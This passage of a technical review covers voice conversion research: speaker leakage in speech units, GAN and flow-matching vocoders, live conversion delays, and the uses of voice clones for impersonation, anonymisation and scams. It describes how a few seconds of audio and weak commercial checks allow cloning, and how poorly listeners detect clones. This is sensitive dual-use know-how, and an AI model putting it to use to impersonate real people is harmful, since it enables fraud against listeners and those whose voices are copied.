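Other researchers leave the traces in the codes and train the decoder to ignore them. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Flow Matching with A Unified Guidance Framework*, explain leakage as a shortcut that the decoder learns. In ordinary training, the codes and the voice sample match, so the decoder can get information about the voice from either.

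To keep the decoder from relying on the codes for the speaker's voice, the researchers change the voice before extracting the codes. A conversion or text-to-speech system re-creates the training recording in a different voice, and signal processing then randomly shifts its pitch and loudness. The decoder has to rebuild the original recording from the codes of the altered one, so it makes errors if it takes the voice from them. When the system converted speech between different people, the output's similarity to the target speaker rose from 0.793 to 0.869 on one set of recordings and from 0.730 to 0.792 on another. Genuine recordings of two different people scored about 0.1.

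Yu and colleagues didn't report similarity to the source speaker, so the reduction in leakage is an inference from these gains. They had to produce 30,000 hours of altered speech in advance, which doubled the training set for that stage.

The developers of *Zero-VC* looked more closely at what such alteration costs. They altered the training audio with speaker anonymisation, which gives a recording an invented voice while trying to keep the words and melody. The training then works in the same way: an encoder processes the anonymised recording, and the decoder rebuilds the original with the help of a sample of the real speaker's voice. They compared anonymisation with two earlier ways of altering the audio, and trained the same converter on each:

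| Alteration | Similarity of altered audio to source | Word error rate of altered audio | Word error rate of trained converter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal processing (from LSCodec) | 0.704 | 2.15% | 2.64% |
| Voice conversion (from Seed-VC) | 0.411 | 4.45% | 2.67% |
| Speaker anonymisation | 0.119 | 8.33% | 3.82% |

Anonymisation removed the most of the speaker's voice but also damaged the words most. The converter trained on anonymised audio made fewer than half as many word errors as that audio, presumably because in use it processes the unaltered source recording. The remaining loss was a little over one word in a hundred. This converter's output also kept the least of the source speaker's voice and came closest to the target's. After longer training, the final system had a similarity of 0.171 to the source speaker, compared with 0.402 for Seed-VC-Small, though Seed-VC-Small had a lower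 word error rate (2.47% against 3.96%).

Zero-VC has no quantiser and passes continuous features to the decoder. These features keep enough of the melody that the system doesn't need a separate pitch estimate, which often requires waiting for later frames, so it can process speech in steps of 20 milliseconds without looking ahead. When the system is in use, the encoder processes the source speaker's real voice, but the features don't have to be free of that voice because the decoder has learned to ignore it. Some designs build similar resistance into the vocoder itself.

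### What "speaker-independent" can mean

If units were strictly speaker-independent, a sentence would produce the same units whoever said it. None of these systems achieves that, and a converter meant to preserve delivery shouldn't. People can be identified partly by their delivery, so units that preserve it reveal something about the source speaker.

Discrete units can still reveal who is speaking. *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens* points out that researchers often assumed otherwise without sufficient checks, although earlier work had already found accessible speaker information in the units. *21Codec* (2026) describes a method that lowered a probe's success at identifying the speaker from 7.36% to 5.14%, but also made the speech somewhat less intelligible. The probe had 41,481 speakers to choose from, so even the lower rate is more than 2,000 times the 0.002% expected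 from guessing.

Yet the speech generated from the same codes took on new voices quite well. When the voice sample came from a different person, the speech's similarity to that person was 0.763, compared with 0.869 when the sample came from the original speaker. A classifier can therefore learn a good deal about the original speaker from the codes even when a listener can learn little from the converted recording. *Where Does Timbre Hide?* finds a similar gap between software and people in ordinary recordings. In a test with 45 listeners, frequencies between 1 and 8 kHz dominated the impression of a voice, but software could also use the band above 8 kHz to tell speakers apart.

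Researchers who claim speaker independence need to specify whether they mean the units or the converted speech. For units, they should report the probe, the number of speakers and the chance rate, and include a verification test, because Kanade's codes looked almost anonymous in identification but not in verification. For converted speech, they should report its similarity to the source speaker alongside the score for two unrelated people. The distinction matters most when someone stores or shares the units. A decoder that ignores the source speaker's voice does not protect that person if another party can analyse the units directly. Traces of the source speaker that reach the converted speech can help investigators identify that person.

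## How a vocoder turns units into speech in another voice

One second of speech at 16 kHz is a list of 16,000 measurements. In the system that Polyak and colleagues built, HuBERT reduces that second to 50 units, so the vocoder has to produce 320 measurements for each unit. Each unit specifies roughly one speech sound, and the vocoder has to supply everything else, including the timbre, the breath and creak in the voice, the exact strength of each frequency, and the phase, which is missing even from a spectrogram. Flaws in this added detail are among the traces that detectors of synthetic speech look for.

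Hsu, Remez and colleagues (2022) point out in *ReVISE*, a paper on restoring damaged speech, that many different clean recordings could lie behind the same badly distorted one. Much the same applies to units, since many different waves could fit the same sequence. This causes a problem in training. If two waves fit a stretch of vowel equally well, but one lags the other by half a cycle, their average is silence. A network trained only to minimise its distance from the original wave would drift towards such averages, and its speech would sound weak and muffled.

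### Training against discriminators

A generative adversarial network (GAN) avoids the averaging by training two kinds of network against each other. A discriminator learns to tell genuine recordings from generated ones, while a generator learns to produce waves that the discriminator classifies as genuine. The discriminator can easily detect an averaged wave, so the generator does better by producing one realistic wave than a blend of several. Polyak and colleagues adapted HiFi-GAN, a GAN vocoder introduced by Kong, Kim and Bae (2020).

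HiFi-GAN's generator turns a mel spectrogram into a sound wave. Each column of the spectrogram covers 256 audio samples at 22.05 kHz, so the generator must lengthen the sequence 256-fold. It does this in three or four steps, using layers that turn each value into several (transposed convolutions). After each step, several stacks of filters process the sequence in parallel, some covering a few neighbouring values and others a wide span, and the generator adds their outputs. It receives no random noise, so the same input always gives the same wave.

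Kong and colleagues trained the HiFi-GAN vocoder against two sets of discriminators. One set, the multi-period discriminator, has five parts, with periods of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11. The part with period 3 splits the audio measurements into three strands (the 1st, 4th, 7th and so on, then the 2nd, 5th, 8th and so on) and processes each separately. At 22,050 measurements per second, the wave of a voice at 210 Hz repeats every 105 measurements, so each strand repeats every 35 values. The periods are prime numbers so that the parts overlap as little as possible.

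The multi-scale discriminator processes neighbouring measurements together, in the original wave and in two smoothed versions that average them in twos and fours. It can therefore check the continuity that the strands break up, but the smoothing weakens high frequencies. In one experiment, the researchers labelled pure tones true or false by frequency and trained a classifier based on each design. When only 0.1% of the training tones were labelled false, the multi-period classifier was right on 85% of a balanced test set, while the multi-scale classifier was right on 50%, the level expected by chance.

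If x is a genuine recording, s its spectrogram, G the generator and D a discriminator, the discriminator's loss is

L_D = (D(x) − 1)² + D(G(s))²

so it learns to score genuine speech near 1 and generated speech near 0. The generator's loss has three terms:

L_G = (D(G(s)) − 1)² + 2 L_FM + 45 L_mel

The first is the adversarial loss. If the discriminator scores an output at 0.3, this term is 0.49, and it falls to zero as the score approaches 1. Training with this loss reduces unnatural detail, including unnatural phase. But HiFi-GAN's discriminators don't receive the spectrogram, so they can't detect when a natural-sounding wave contains the wrong sounds.

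The mel reconstruction loss, L_mel, is the average absolute difference between the mel spectrograms of the output and the original. It stabilises the early stages of training, but it does not measure differences in phase.

The feature matching loss, L_FM, compares the discriminator's internal values for the original audio and the generator's output, layer by layer. This gives the generator many finer differences to reduce, in addition to the single score from the adversarial loss.

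To measure what the parts contribute, Kong and colleagues removed or changed them one at a time in a small version of the vocoder and asked listeners to rate the speech from 1 to 5:

| Version | Naturalness |
|---|---|
| Genuine recordings | 4.57 |
| Complete vocoder | 4.10 |
| No multi-period discriminator | 2.28 |
| No multi-scale discriminator | 3.74 |
| No mel reconstruction loss | 3.25 |
| Filters of one span only | 3.92 |
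| Periods of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 | 3.90 |

The multi-period discriminator matters most by far, probably because voiced speech repeats so regularly that listeners notice small faults in the pattern. The experiment didn't include a version without feature matching.

In one listening test, the largest version of HiFi-GAN scored 4.36 out of 5, against 4.45 for genuine recordings. It generated speech 168 times faster than real time on a graphics card. A WaveNet scored 4.02 and needed about five minutes to generate one second of speech. For nine speakers who were not in the training data, HiFi-GAN scored 3.77 and genuine recordings scored 3.79.

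### Voices and rooms outside the training data

A converter's vocoder has to cope with whatever voice a user supplies. Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *BigVGAN*, attribute part of the difficulty to the activation function, the simple curve that a network applies to each value between layers. HiFi-GAN's is made of two straight lines and contains nothing periodic. They replaced it with a function called Snake:

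f(x) = x + (1/α) sin²(αx)

Here α sets the frequency of the ripple, and the network learns a separate α for each of its channels. Snake can also create frequencies too high for the sampling rate, which then appear as false lower frequencies (aliasing), so BigVGAN filters them out at each step. The largest model has 112 million parameters, eight times as many as HiFi-GAN, and still runs about 45 times faster than real time.

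On English audiobooks, listeners rated HiFi-GAN and BigVGAN almost equally natural, at 4.08 and 4.11. Lee and colleagues had expected this, because a vocoder that always produces a pleasant "average" voice can score well when listeners don't hear the original. When listeners compared each output with the original, HiFi-GAN scored 4.15 and BigVGAN 4.26. In languages absent from training, the gap was wider for noisy recordings (4.13 against 4.26 with added noise, 4.21 against 4.38 with real room noise) and almost vanished for clean ones.

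A vocoder loses very little when it receives a full spectrogram. In their review of speech tokens, Guo and colleagues measured a word error rate of 1.18% for speech that BigVGAN rebuilt from spectrograms, against 1.16% for the original recordings, and a speaker similarity of 0.997. Most of the quality loss in code-based converters must therefore occur earlier, or in the step that turns units into something as detailed as a spectrogram.

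### Units straight into the vocoder

Polyak and colleagues left that step out. Their vocoder is a HiFi-GAN generator that takes three inputs in place of a spectrogram:

1. Content units from HuBERT, CPC or a VQ-VAE.
2. F0 codes. An algorithm measures the pitch 200 times a second, and a small VQ-VAE compresses the result to 12.5 codes a second from a codebook of 20.
3. A speaker embedding from a network trained for speaker verification.

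Lookup tables turn the content and F0 codes into vectors. The system stretches both sequences to the same length, joins them, and attaches the same speaker embedding to every frame. The discriminators and loss weights come from HiFi-GAN. All three encoders stay fixed while the vocoder trains.

The researchers tested the units on VCTK by reconstructing recordings with the original speaker's embedding and by converting them with another speaker's embedding.

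| Units | Naturalness, reconstruction | Naturalness, conversion | Word error rate, reconstruction | Word error rate, conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 3.41 | 3.58 | 11.4% | 12.7% |
| CPC | 3.33 | 3.42 | 14.5% | 16.0% |
| VQ-VAE | 3.39 | 3.08 | 19.8% | 29.4% |
| Genuine recordings | 4.08 | 4.11 | 4.3% | 4.3% |

HuBERT and VQ-VAE units sounded about equally natural in reconstruction, so that test would not have helped anyone choose between them. In conversion, the VQ-VAE units produced more than twice as many word errors and sounded worse, scoring 3.08 for naturalness against HuBERT's 3.58, though the margins of error overlap slightly. When the same corpus was converted into the LJSpeech voice, HuBERT scored 3.71 and the VQ-VAE 2.90, and the margins were well apart.

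Good reconstruction doesn't imply good conversion, because traces of the source speaker conflict with the speaker embedding only in conversion. Polyak and colleagues attribute the artefacts to speaker information left in the VQ-VAE units. Their speaker verification results support this. The equal error rate for matching a converted recording to its target speaker was 11.6% with VQ-VAE units and 6.0% with HuBERT units.

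The VQ-VAE also had the highest bit rate, 800 bits per second against HuBERT's 350, so its units could carry more information about the voice. Bit rate can't be the whole explanation, because CPC units used 700 bits per second and converted nearly as well as HuBERT's. The VQ-VAE was trained to rebuild the whole signal, including pitch and voice.

A further test checked whether the units themselves carried pitch. The researchers replaced each speaker's F0 input with a flat line at the speaker's average pitch and counted F0 frame errors against the original melody. A high error rate is desirable here because it means that the F0 input controls the pitch. Errors rose from 10.4% to 26.7% with HuBERT units and from 11.1% to 27.0% with CPC units, but only from 5.6% to 7.8% with VQ-VAE units. The output from VQ-VAE units still followed the original melody, so those units must have contained the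 pitch. That explains why they gave the best F0 accuracy in reconstruction, and it would make a man's pitch hard to remove when the target is a woman. The errors for HuBERT stay far below 100% partly because a flat line is often within 20% of the true pitch in calm reading.

Polyak and colleagues also used the system to compress speech. With a HuBERT codebook of 50 entries, it needs about 365 bits a second, 300 for the content and about 65 for the F0 codes. In a MUSHRA listening test on five speakers absent from training, it scored higher than Opus at 9,000 bits a second, Codec2 at 2,400 and LPCNet at 1,600. The 365 bits exclude the speaker embedding, which the receiver also needs. The sender transmits it only once, but at 32 bits per number it would take 8,192 bits, as much as 22 seconds of codes. High listening scores at this bit rate don't guarantee accurate words, since the word error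 rate was 11.4% with 100 codes.

### Supplying the target voice

A vocoder trained on one person's speech needs no speaker input. In ReVISE, Hsu and colleagues also removed the F0 input when they trained a unit vocoder on the LJSpeech recordings. They chose recordings with little variation because fewer waveforms then match each sequence of units, which reduces artefacts. The drawback is that the vocoder largely makes up the melody.

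Polyak and colleagues also tried a table with one learned vector per person. It worked slightly better than speaker embeddings, but only for people in the training data.

A speaker embedding can represent any speaker, but a single vector leaves out a lot of information about the voice. *Phoenix TTS* describes a text-to-speech test in which the language model received either one pretrained speaker embedding or a sequence of 32 vectors from an encoder trained with the system. In English, similarity to the target speaker was 0.625 with the single embedding and 0.720 with the sequence. In Chinese, the scores were closer, at 0.762 and 0.778. The test changed the input to the language model that predicts the units, so part of the loss in similarity may come from delivery rather than timbre.

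The richest option is to give the decoder a reference recording of the target speaker, processed into features frame by frame, so the network can look up how this person produces a particular sound. But the recording also contains words and a melody, and the decoder may copy them, as one baseline did in the Kanade tests.

*X-VC* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a converter for live speech, uses an embedding and a reference recording together. On Chinese speech, similarity to the target fell from 0.72 to 0.61 without the embedding, and to 0.66 when the reference features stayed fixed instead of being updated from layer to layer along with the source speech.

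### A vocoder that takes its voice from a recording

Guo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *vec2wav 2.0*, build voice conversion entirely around the vocoder. They take the content from vq-wav2vec, an earlier self-supervised model with its own quantiser, which produces a pair of codes every 10 milliseconds. These codes keep much of the intonation but also, as the researchers acknowledge, measurable traces of the original speaker. They did not try to remove these traces, arguing that strictly separating content from speaker can damage prosody and is unnecessary if the vocoder has enough control over timbre.

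The target voice comes from a few seconds of reference speech. WavLM turns this speech into vectors, which are taken from its sixth layer because early layers carry a lot of information about timbre. The vocoder uses these vectors in two places. At the start, a small network processes the content codes and retrieves matching information from the reference by attention, a weighted lookup over all its frames. The lookup ignores the order of the frames, so it keeps the timbre of the reference but mostly loses the words and melody.

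The second place is the Snake function of a BigVGAN generator. The researchers average the reference vectors into one vector s and let it adjust the ripple:

T(s) = tanh(Ws + b)

f(x, s) = x + sin²((α + T(s)) x) / (β + ½T(s))

W and b are learned, and tanh keeps every adjustment between −1 and 1. BigVGAN uses the same ripple frequency for every voice, but here the ripple's frequency and size both change with the target speaker in every layer of the generator.

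Training needs no labels. The system takes a reference clip from the same recording it has to rebuild, and the clip is a third to a half as long as that recording. The training data was about 360 hours of English audiobooks.

For the main test, they converted 20 recordings by ten speakers into the voices of ten others, with three seconds of reference speech each. Listeners rated naturalness and similarity from 1 to 5:

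| System | Naturalness | Similarity (listeners) | Word error rate | F0 correlation with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vec2wav 2.0 | 4.51 | 4.46 | 3.29% | 0.722 |
| Diff-HierVC | 4.23 | 4.10 | 1.59% | 0.740 |
| DiffVC | 4.08 | 3.75 | 6.33% | 0.153 |
| FACodec | 4.02 | 3.77 | 1.15% | 0.517 |
| YourTTS | 3.77 | 3.47 | 3.95% | 0.758 |
| Genuine source recordings | 4.70 | – | 1.10% | 1.000 |

vec2wav 2.0 had the best ratings by more than the margins of error, but FACodec and Diff-HierVC preserved the words better. Guo and colleagues blame mainly the quantisation in vq-wav2vec, which a vocoder can't repair. With reference speech in five other European languages, the similarity rating was 4.33, although the training data was all English.

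A separate test compared vec2wav 2.0 with CosyVoice, an industrial system trained on about 300 times as much data. Listeners' ratings for naturalness (4.22 and 4.20) and similarity (4.29 and 4.23) differed by well within the margins of error, but CosyVoice made fewer than half as many word errors. vec2wav 2.0 had scored 4.51 for naturalness in the other test, so its ratings depend partly on what else the listeners heard.

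The researchers trained vec2wav 2.0 and its predecessor on three kinds of units, from vq-wav2vec, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. The new vocoder came closer to the target speaker with all three and kept about as much of the melody. To find out which parts mattered, they also replaced the adaptive Snake function with the ordinary one, and then BigVGAN with HiFi-GAN. Most of the improvement came from the reference features and the network that processes them, and the adaptive function added a further gain. All these comparisons used a verifier's scores, not listeners' ratings.

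### Cleaner units or a stronger vocoder

The vec2wav 2.0 results suggest that a strong vocoder can produce the target voice even when the units carry traces of the source speaker's voice. The review of speech tokens, by much the same group, is broadly consistent with this. Across seven kinds of unit with the same vocoder design, pitch (F0) correlation with the source varied far more (0.348 to 0.759) than similarity to the target speaker (0.814 to 0.880).

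Neither study measured how close the output was to the source speaker, so some leakage may have gone unnoticed.

Kim and Nam (2026) put more effort into the units in *SDP-Codec*. They start from the vectors that vq-wav2vec computes before its own quantiser, which keep more detail, and pass them through a codebook of only 300 entries. A codebook this small would lose the melody, so they add F0 to the input after removing each speaker's average pitch and range. The decoder restores the target's range from the reference recording. A probe identified the speaker from these codes 6.9% of the time, against 15.5% for LSCodec's codes, which come from a more elaborate training procedure. Random guessing among the roughly 2,500 speakers would succeed about 0.04% of the time, so the codes still carry some information about the speaker.

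They then compared the systems with 27 listeners, who rated similarity on a scale of only four points:

| System | Similarity (listeners, 1 to 4) | Similarity (verifier) | Naturalness (1 to 5) | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vevo | 3.43 | 0.789 | 3.88 | 9.7% |
| SDP-Codec | 3.20 | 0.813 | 3.89 | 7.0% |
| vec2wav 2.0 | 2.63 | 0.808 | 3.68 | 6.5% |
| LSCodec | 2.34 | 0.797 | 3.76 | 7.5% |

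Listeners judged vec2wav 2.0 clearly less similar to the target than SDP-Codec or Vevo, which both force the content through a tighter bottleneck. The verifier ranked Vevo last and gave SDP-Codec and vec2wav 2.0 similar scores. The vec2wav 2.0 ablations used the same verifier, so its scores there are weaker evidence than they look. Kim and Nam were testing their own system, with 30 samples, and Vevo was trained on 60,000 hours of speech, far more than the others.

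But the comparison doesn't show that clean units are enough. LSCodec was designed to remove the speaker and came last with listeners. SDP-Codec's decoder also uses vec2wav 2.0's two main techniques, the lookup that ignores order and the adaptive Snake function. Its advantage over vec2wav 2.0 therefore came from better units combined with much the same control over timbre.

Removing more of the source speaker's voice from the units also makes the words less accurate. Kim and Nam trained a version of their system on vq-wav2vec's quantised codes instead of the continuous vectors from before quantisation. Similarity to the target voice rose from 0.813 to 0.832, but the word error rate rose from 7.0% to 8.2%. They kept the continuous vectors because they considered word accuracy the system's main weakness.

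A vocoder can suppress some of the source speaker's voice, but it can't recover a consonant that the quantiser got wrong. It therefore seems better to let the units keep slightly too much of that voice and have the vocoder remove some of it. Altering the voice in the training audio, as Yu and colleagues and *Zero-VC* did, follows the same logic. It is still unclear how much of the source voice the vocoder can remove, since few studies report listeners' ratings of similarity to both the source and target speakers.

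### Predicting a spectrogram first

Other converters, including van Niekerk and colleagues' system, turn the units into a mel spectrogram before the vocoder runs. Splitting the task makes each part easier to train, and researchers can use a ready-made vocoder for the second step. Generating the waveform directly from units needs adversarial training throughout, which can be unstable. Lee and colleagues found that the largest BigVGAN collapsed early in training until they lowered the learning rate and limited the size of the gradients.

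Using two stages creates a problem, because the vocoder is trained on spectrograms of real speech but has to work with predicted ones. Kong and colleagues measured the effect in text-to-speech. Listeners rated HiFi-GAN's output from predicted spectrograms at 3.91, which rose to 4.18 after the vocoder was trained further on predicted spectrograms. Real recordings scored 4.23.

An ordinary network that predicts a spectrogram also tends towards averages, since many spectrograms fit the same units. Flow matching, which Vevo and many other recent systems use, avoids this by starting from random noise and moving it step by step towards a realistic spectrogram. For a noise value y₀ and a true value y₁, the training procedure picks a time t between 0 and 1 and mixes them:

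yₜ = t y₁ + (1 − t) y₀

The network receives yₜ, t and the conditions c (the units and the target voice), and learns to predict the direction of travel by minimising

‖v(yₜ, t, c) − (y₁ − y₀)‖²

Suppose that in one cell of the spectrogram the noise is −0.4 and the true value is 1.2. At t = 0.25 the mixture is 0, and the system should predict 1.6, the full distance from noise to speech. In use, the true value is unknown, so the system starts from fresh noise, predicts a direction, moves a short way, and repeats. Early on, many outcomes are possible and the predicted direction is an average over them. As the mixture takes shape, the prediction narrows to one outcome. A single large step usually gives poor results because it relies on the early average.

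Networks often reproduce the target voice by a method similar to filling a gap. In training, the network sees part of a recording's spectrogram and has to complete the rest. In conversion, it sees the reference recording and continues in the same voice, using the source speaker's units. According to the review by Guo and colleagues, this method also needs units for the reference recording, takes more computation because of its repeated steps, and had been shown to work only with massive training data.

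The decoder in *Phoenix TTS* generates 64 numbers for each 40-millisecond unit. These numbers are a compressed form of sound, which another network turns into a wave. Using mel spectrograms at 93.75 frames a second instead lowered similarity to the target voice from 0.697 to 0.597. *Phoenix TTS* trains the units and decoder together, so training can adjust the codebook to reduce errors in the sound. Training them separately raised the word error rate in conversion from 2.54% to 2.70% and lowered the similarity to 0.682. Those last two differences are small, and the paper gives no margins of error for them.

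Other researchers reduce the number of steps to one. Mean flow models learn the average direction over a whole interval of the generation process, so the system can cover it in a single step. Kaneko, Kameoka and colleagues (2026), in *MeanVoiceFlow2*, found that with one-step conversion the content encoder replaced the decoder as the slowest part. They trained a lighter encoder together with the decoder, using the output of their earlier model as a guide. The new system ran about nine times faster, sounded better and matched the target speaker about as well.

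### Quality in 2026

The usual benchmark for recent converters, Seed-TTS-Eval, combines English and Chinese recordings of speakers who are not in the systems' training data. A speech recogniser got 2.30% of words wrong in English speech from the Phoenix TTS converter and 1.98% in Chinese, compared with 1.96% and 1.33% in the genuine source recordings. The converted speech scored 0.72 for similarity to the target speaker in English and 0.77 in Chinese. Genuine recordings scored 0.73 and 0.76 in the same paper's text-to-speech tests, which gives a rough upper limit. Seed-VC, which many papers use for comparison, scored 0.56 in English and 0.73 in Chinese.

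By these measures, converted speech is close to genuine speech for short recordings in two well-resourced languages. Its melody follows the source less closely. Kim and Nam compared eight converters, and none had an F0 correlation with the source above 0.62. Voice similarity also varies more between languages than one would expect from the best scores. X-VC, for example, scored 0.63 in English and 0.73 in Chinese.

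### Converting live speech

Unlike a live converter, one that works on a finished recording can use the whole sentence to identify each sound. "Bin" and "pin" differ mainly in how soon the vocal folds start vibrating after the lips open, so an encoder that must identify the consonant as the lips open can't do so reliably. Waiting for more sound makes the consonant easier to identify but delays the output.

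Zheng and colleagues divide the delay into the time spent collecting enough audio to start and the time spent computing. X-VC collects 240 milliseconds of audio: 120 for the stretch being converted, 20 for a smooth join with the next stretch and 100 of look-ahead. Computing takes another 58 milliseconds on a graphics card. X-VC also processes up to two seconds of earlier speech each time, which adds computation but doesn't lengthen the wait for audio.

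They tested three systems on Chinese speech, live and on whole recordings. MeanVC works in chunks in both modes, so its two rows differ less in method than the others:

| System | Delay | Word error rate | Similarity to target | Predicted naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VC, whole recording | – | 1.99% | 0.73 | 2.69 |
| X-VC, live | 298 ms | 2.65% | 0.72 | 2.35 |
| Seed-VC (tiny), whole recording | – | 1.79% | 0.60 | 3.08 |
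| Seed-VC (tiny), live | 501 ms | 3.36% | 0.60 | 2.46 |
| MeanVC, whole recording | – | 3.89% | 0.73 | 2.81 |
| MeanVC, live | 282 ms | 4.89% | 0.72 | 2.22 |

Live conversion hardly affected similarity to the target speaker, because the systems extract the target's features from the reference recording beforehand. It did reduce naturalness and increase word errors, which rose by a third for X-VC and nearly doubled for the small version of Seed-VC. In English, X-VC's errors rose only from 2.83% to 3.14%, so the increase varies with the language or the recordings.

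Shorter delays are possible. *MeanVC* (2025) reports 212 milliseconds, of which 160 are the length of a chunk. The whole system runs on a single processor core in about a third of the available time. Voice conversion takes less than half of that computing time, and the speech recogniser that extracts the content takes nearly as much. *DarkStream* (2025), a system that disguises voices live, has a delay of 84 milliseconds without look-ahead, but it uses 140 milliseconds of look-ahead, for a total delay of 203, because the encoder then predicts the units more accurately.

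*Zero-VC* uses no look-ahead. Listeners rated its similarity to the target voice at 3.88 out of 5, the highest score in a comparison with systems that process whole recordings. It takes about 63 milliseconds on a server processor to convert each second of speech. Its built-in delay is below the 40 to 60 milliseconds that the paper gives as typical of converters with an information bottleneck. However, it made more word errors than Seed-VC-Small.

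## When converted speech becomes impersonation

A live converter lets one person talk on the phone in another person's voice. This becomes impersonation when it leads the listener to believe that the other person is speaking. A human mimic can deceive a listener in the same way without software, and even a perfect conversion isn't impersonation if it deceives nobody.

### What counts as impersonation

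The man with amyloidosis who got his voice back through conversion is clearly not impersonating anyone, because his listeners correctly believe that he is speaking.

Impersonation is harder to judge when the person whose voice is used has consented. For example, an actor might allow a studio to convert a younger colleague's performance into the actor's voice. If the studio tells the audience, it misleads nobody. If it advertises the result as the actor's own performance, the audience believes something false, and this is impersonation under the definition even though the actor consented. Consent largely settles whether the studio has wronged the actor, but it doesn't affect whether the audience knows who is speaking.

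A parody works because the audience knows it is one. When a comedian performs in a politician's converted voice on a comedy programme, listeners know from the setting that the politician isn't speaking. If someone then posts a twenty-second clip without that setting, some listeners will think it is the politician. The sound is the same in both cases, so analysing the audio alone can't show whether it is parody or impersonation.

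Someone whose voice naturally resembles another person's isn't impersonating them just by talking, but is if they use that person's name or let an advertisement imply that they are that person. *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice* (Cole, 2026) describes a Florida police claim that scammers cloned a sheriff's voice for a voicemail about an arrest warrant. In similar scams in Georgia and Pennsylvania, callers sometimes sounded like local officers, according to reports that don't mention AI. A caller who claims to be a named officer is impersonating that officer, whether or not software altered the voice, while a caller who claims only to be "an officer" is committing a different kind of fraud by pretending to hold that job.

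### Voice anonymisation

Voice anonymisation converts speech to a voice that belongs to nobody. The system extracts the content as usual, but generates the speech with an invented speaker embedding, made for example by averaging the embeddings of many people. A witness could give a broadcast interview this way, and a hospital could share patient recordings for research. Listeners may well get the speaker's age or sex wrong, but this isn't impersonation, because they aren't led to think of any particular person.

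An anonymiser has no target voice to match, so its developers judge it by how little of the source speaker remains and how much of the message survives. The anonymised training audio for Zero-VC kept very little of the source speaker's voice, but a speech recogniser got about one word in twelve wrong, which could be a serious loss in a witness statement.

Low similarity scores also don't guarantee that nobody will recognise the speaker. In Vevo's notation, most anonymisers produce W(c₁, s₁, t), which combines the speaker's own words and delivery with an invented timbre, t. A colleague may recognise the rhythm, a favourite phrase or the story itself. Replacing the delivery too would hide more, but it would remove the fear or hesitation that may be the reason for playing the recording instead of printing a transcript.

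An invented voice may happen to resemble a real person's, and a listener may mistake it for that person's voice even though nobody intended this.

### From a good conversion to a successful deception

Even with a good conversion, deceiving someone also depends on whether the impersonator has recordings of the target speaker, whether the result sounds like that speaker to the particular listener, whether it arrives through a believable channel with a believable story, and whether the listener acts without checking.

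Recordings of anyone who posts videos or speaks in public are easy to get. Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*, cites tests by the security company McAfee in which three seconds of speech were enough for a clone with an "85% match" to the speaker. The 85% is hard to interpret because similarity scores depend on the verifier that produced them. But three seconds is plausible, since vec2wav 2.0 also got high similarity ratings from three-second references.

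Commercial safeguards vary. Arshad also describes a March 2025 Consumer Reports assessment in which researchers could easily clone a voice from public audio with four of six products. Those four required users only to tick a box stating that they had the right to clone the voice.

Voice cloning copies some people less well than others. *Acoustic and perceptual differences between standard and accented speech* (2026) finds that listeners rated clones of accented speakers as less similar to the originals, but easier to understand. Cloning probably shifted their pronunciation towards the standard accent. Speaker embeddings did not show this difference once the researchers allowed for how much each person's own recordings vary. A fraudster would get a poorer copy of an accented speaker's voice, but so would an accented speaker who needs a synthetic voice after an illness.

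### Whether listeners take a clone for the person

The usual starting point is *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025). The researchers used a commercial text-to-speech system to clone the voices of 220 American speakers. In one study, 304 people heard pairs of clips, averaging about five seconds each, and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers didn't mention AI. For a fair comparison, they paired each speaker with the other voice in the collection that a speaker verifier rated most similar.

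Listeners recognized the speaker somewhat less reliably in clones than in genuine recordings. While 58.6% of listeners accepted every genuine pair from one speaker, only 26.6% accepted every clone they heard.

*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) reports a much larger test, with 1,290 listeners and 100 American public figures. The real recordings came from interviews and podcasts, and the clones came from another commercial text-to-speech system. Each different-speaker pair had two people of the same gender, age bracket and broad accent group.

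| Pair | Judged the same person, median listener (Barrington and colleagues) | Judged the same person, all answers (Tang and Groh) |
|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one speaker | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone | 83.3% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two speakers | 11.1% | 26% |

Tang and Groh emphasise that listeners judged a clone and its original to be different people in 41% of answers, but listeners also rejected 31% of genuine pairs, so cloning raised the rejection rate by only ten points. On a scale from the bottom row of the table (0%) to the top row, for genuine recordings (100%), clones scored about 77% in this test and 81% in the earlier one. The two experiments therefore agree better than their raw numbers suggest, though the comparison is rough because one study reports medians per listener and the other pools all the answers.

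The raw numbers probably differ because the recordings were made differently. Barrington and colleagues recorded each speaker answering prompts through one web application, while an interview and a podcast can differ in the microphone, the speaker's mood and the year. When Tang and Groh took two segments from the same recording, listeners judged them to be the same person 91% of the time.

Their result is an average over very different clones. A majority of listeners accepted 58% of the 400 clones, a majority rejected 26%, and the rest were ties. Each clone had only about ten judgments, so some of these majorities would change with other listeners. The ten most active listeners supplied 30% of all the judgments in the study, but leaving them out did not change the researchers' ranking of the speech models.

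Recognising a voice and noticing that it is synthetic are separate abilities. In a second study by Barrington and colleagues, 300 other people heard single clips and classified each as real or AI-generated. They correctly classified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The experiments in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* found even less ability. Fifty British listeners labelled clones as human 58% of the time and real voices 62% of the time. Researchers often summarise such results with a sensitivity score,

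d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of real voices labelled human, F is the share of clones labelled human, and z converts a share into its position on the bell curve. Here z(0.62) is 0.305 and z(0.58) is 0.202, so d′ is about 0.10, and zero would mean that listeners couldn't tell the two apart at all. In a repeat with 50 new listeners, the shares were 70% and 72%, and the average d′ was 0.13. The researchers had removed breaths, clicks and background noise from every recording, real ones included. That makes the test harder than an ordinary recording would be, since some of the signs of a living speaker had gone.

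Practice may not make people much better at recognizing AI voices. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to these voices but did not improve their ability to identify them.

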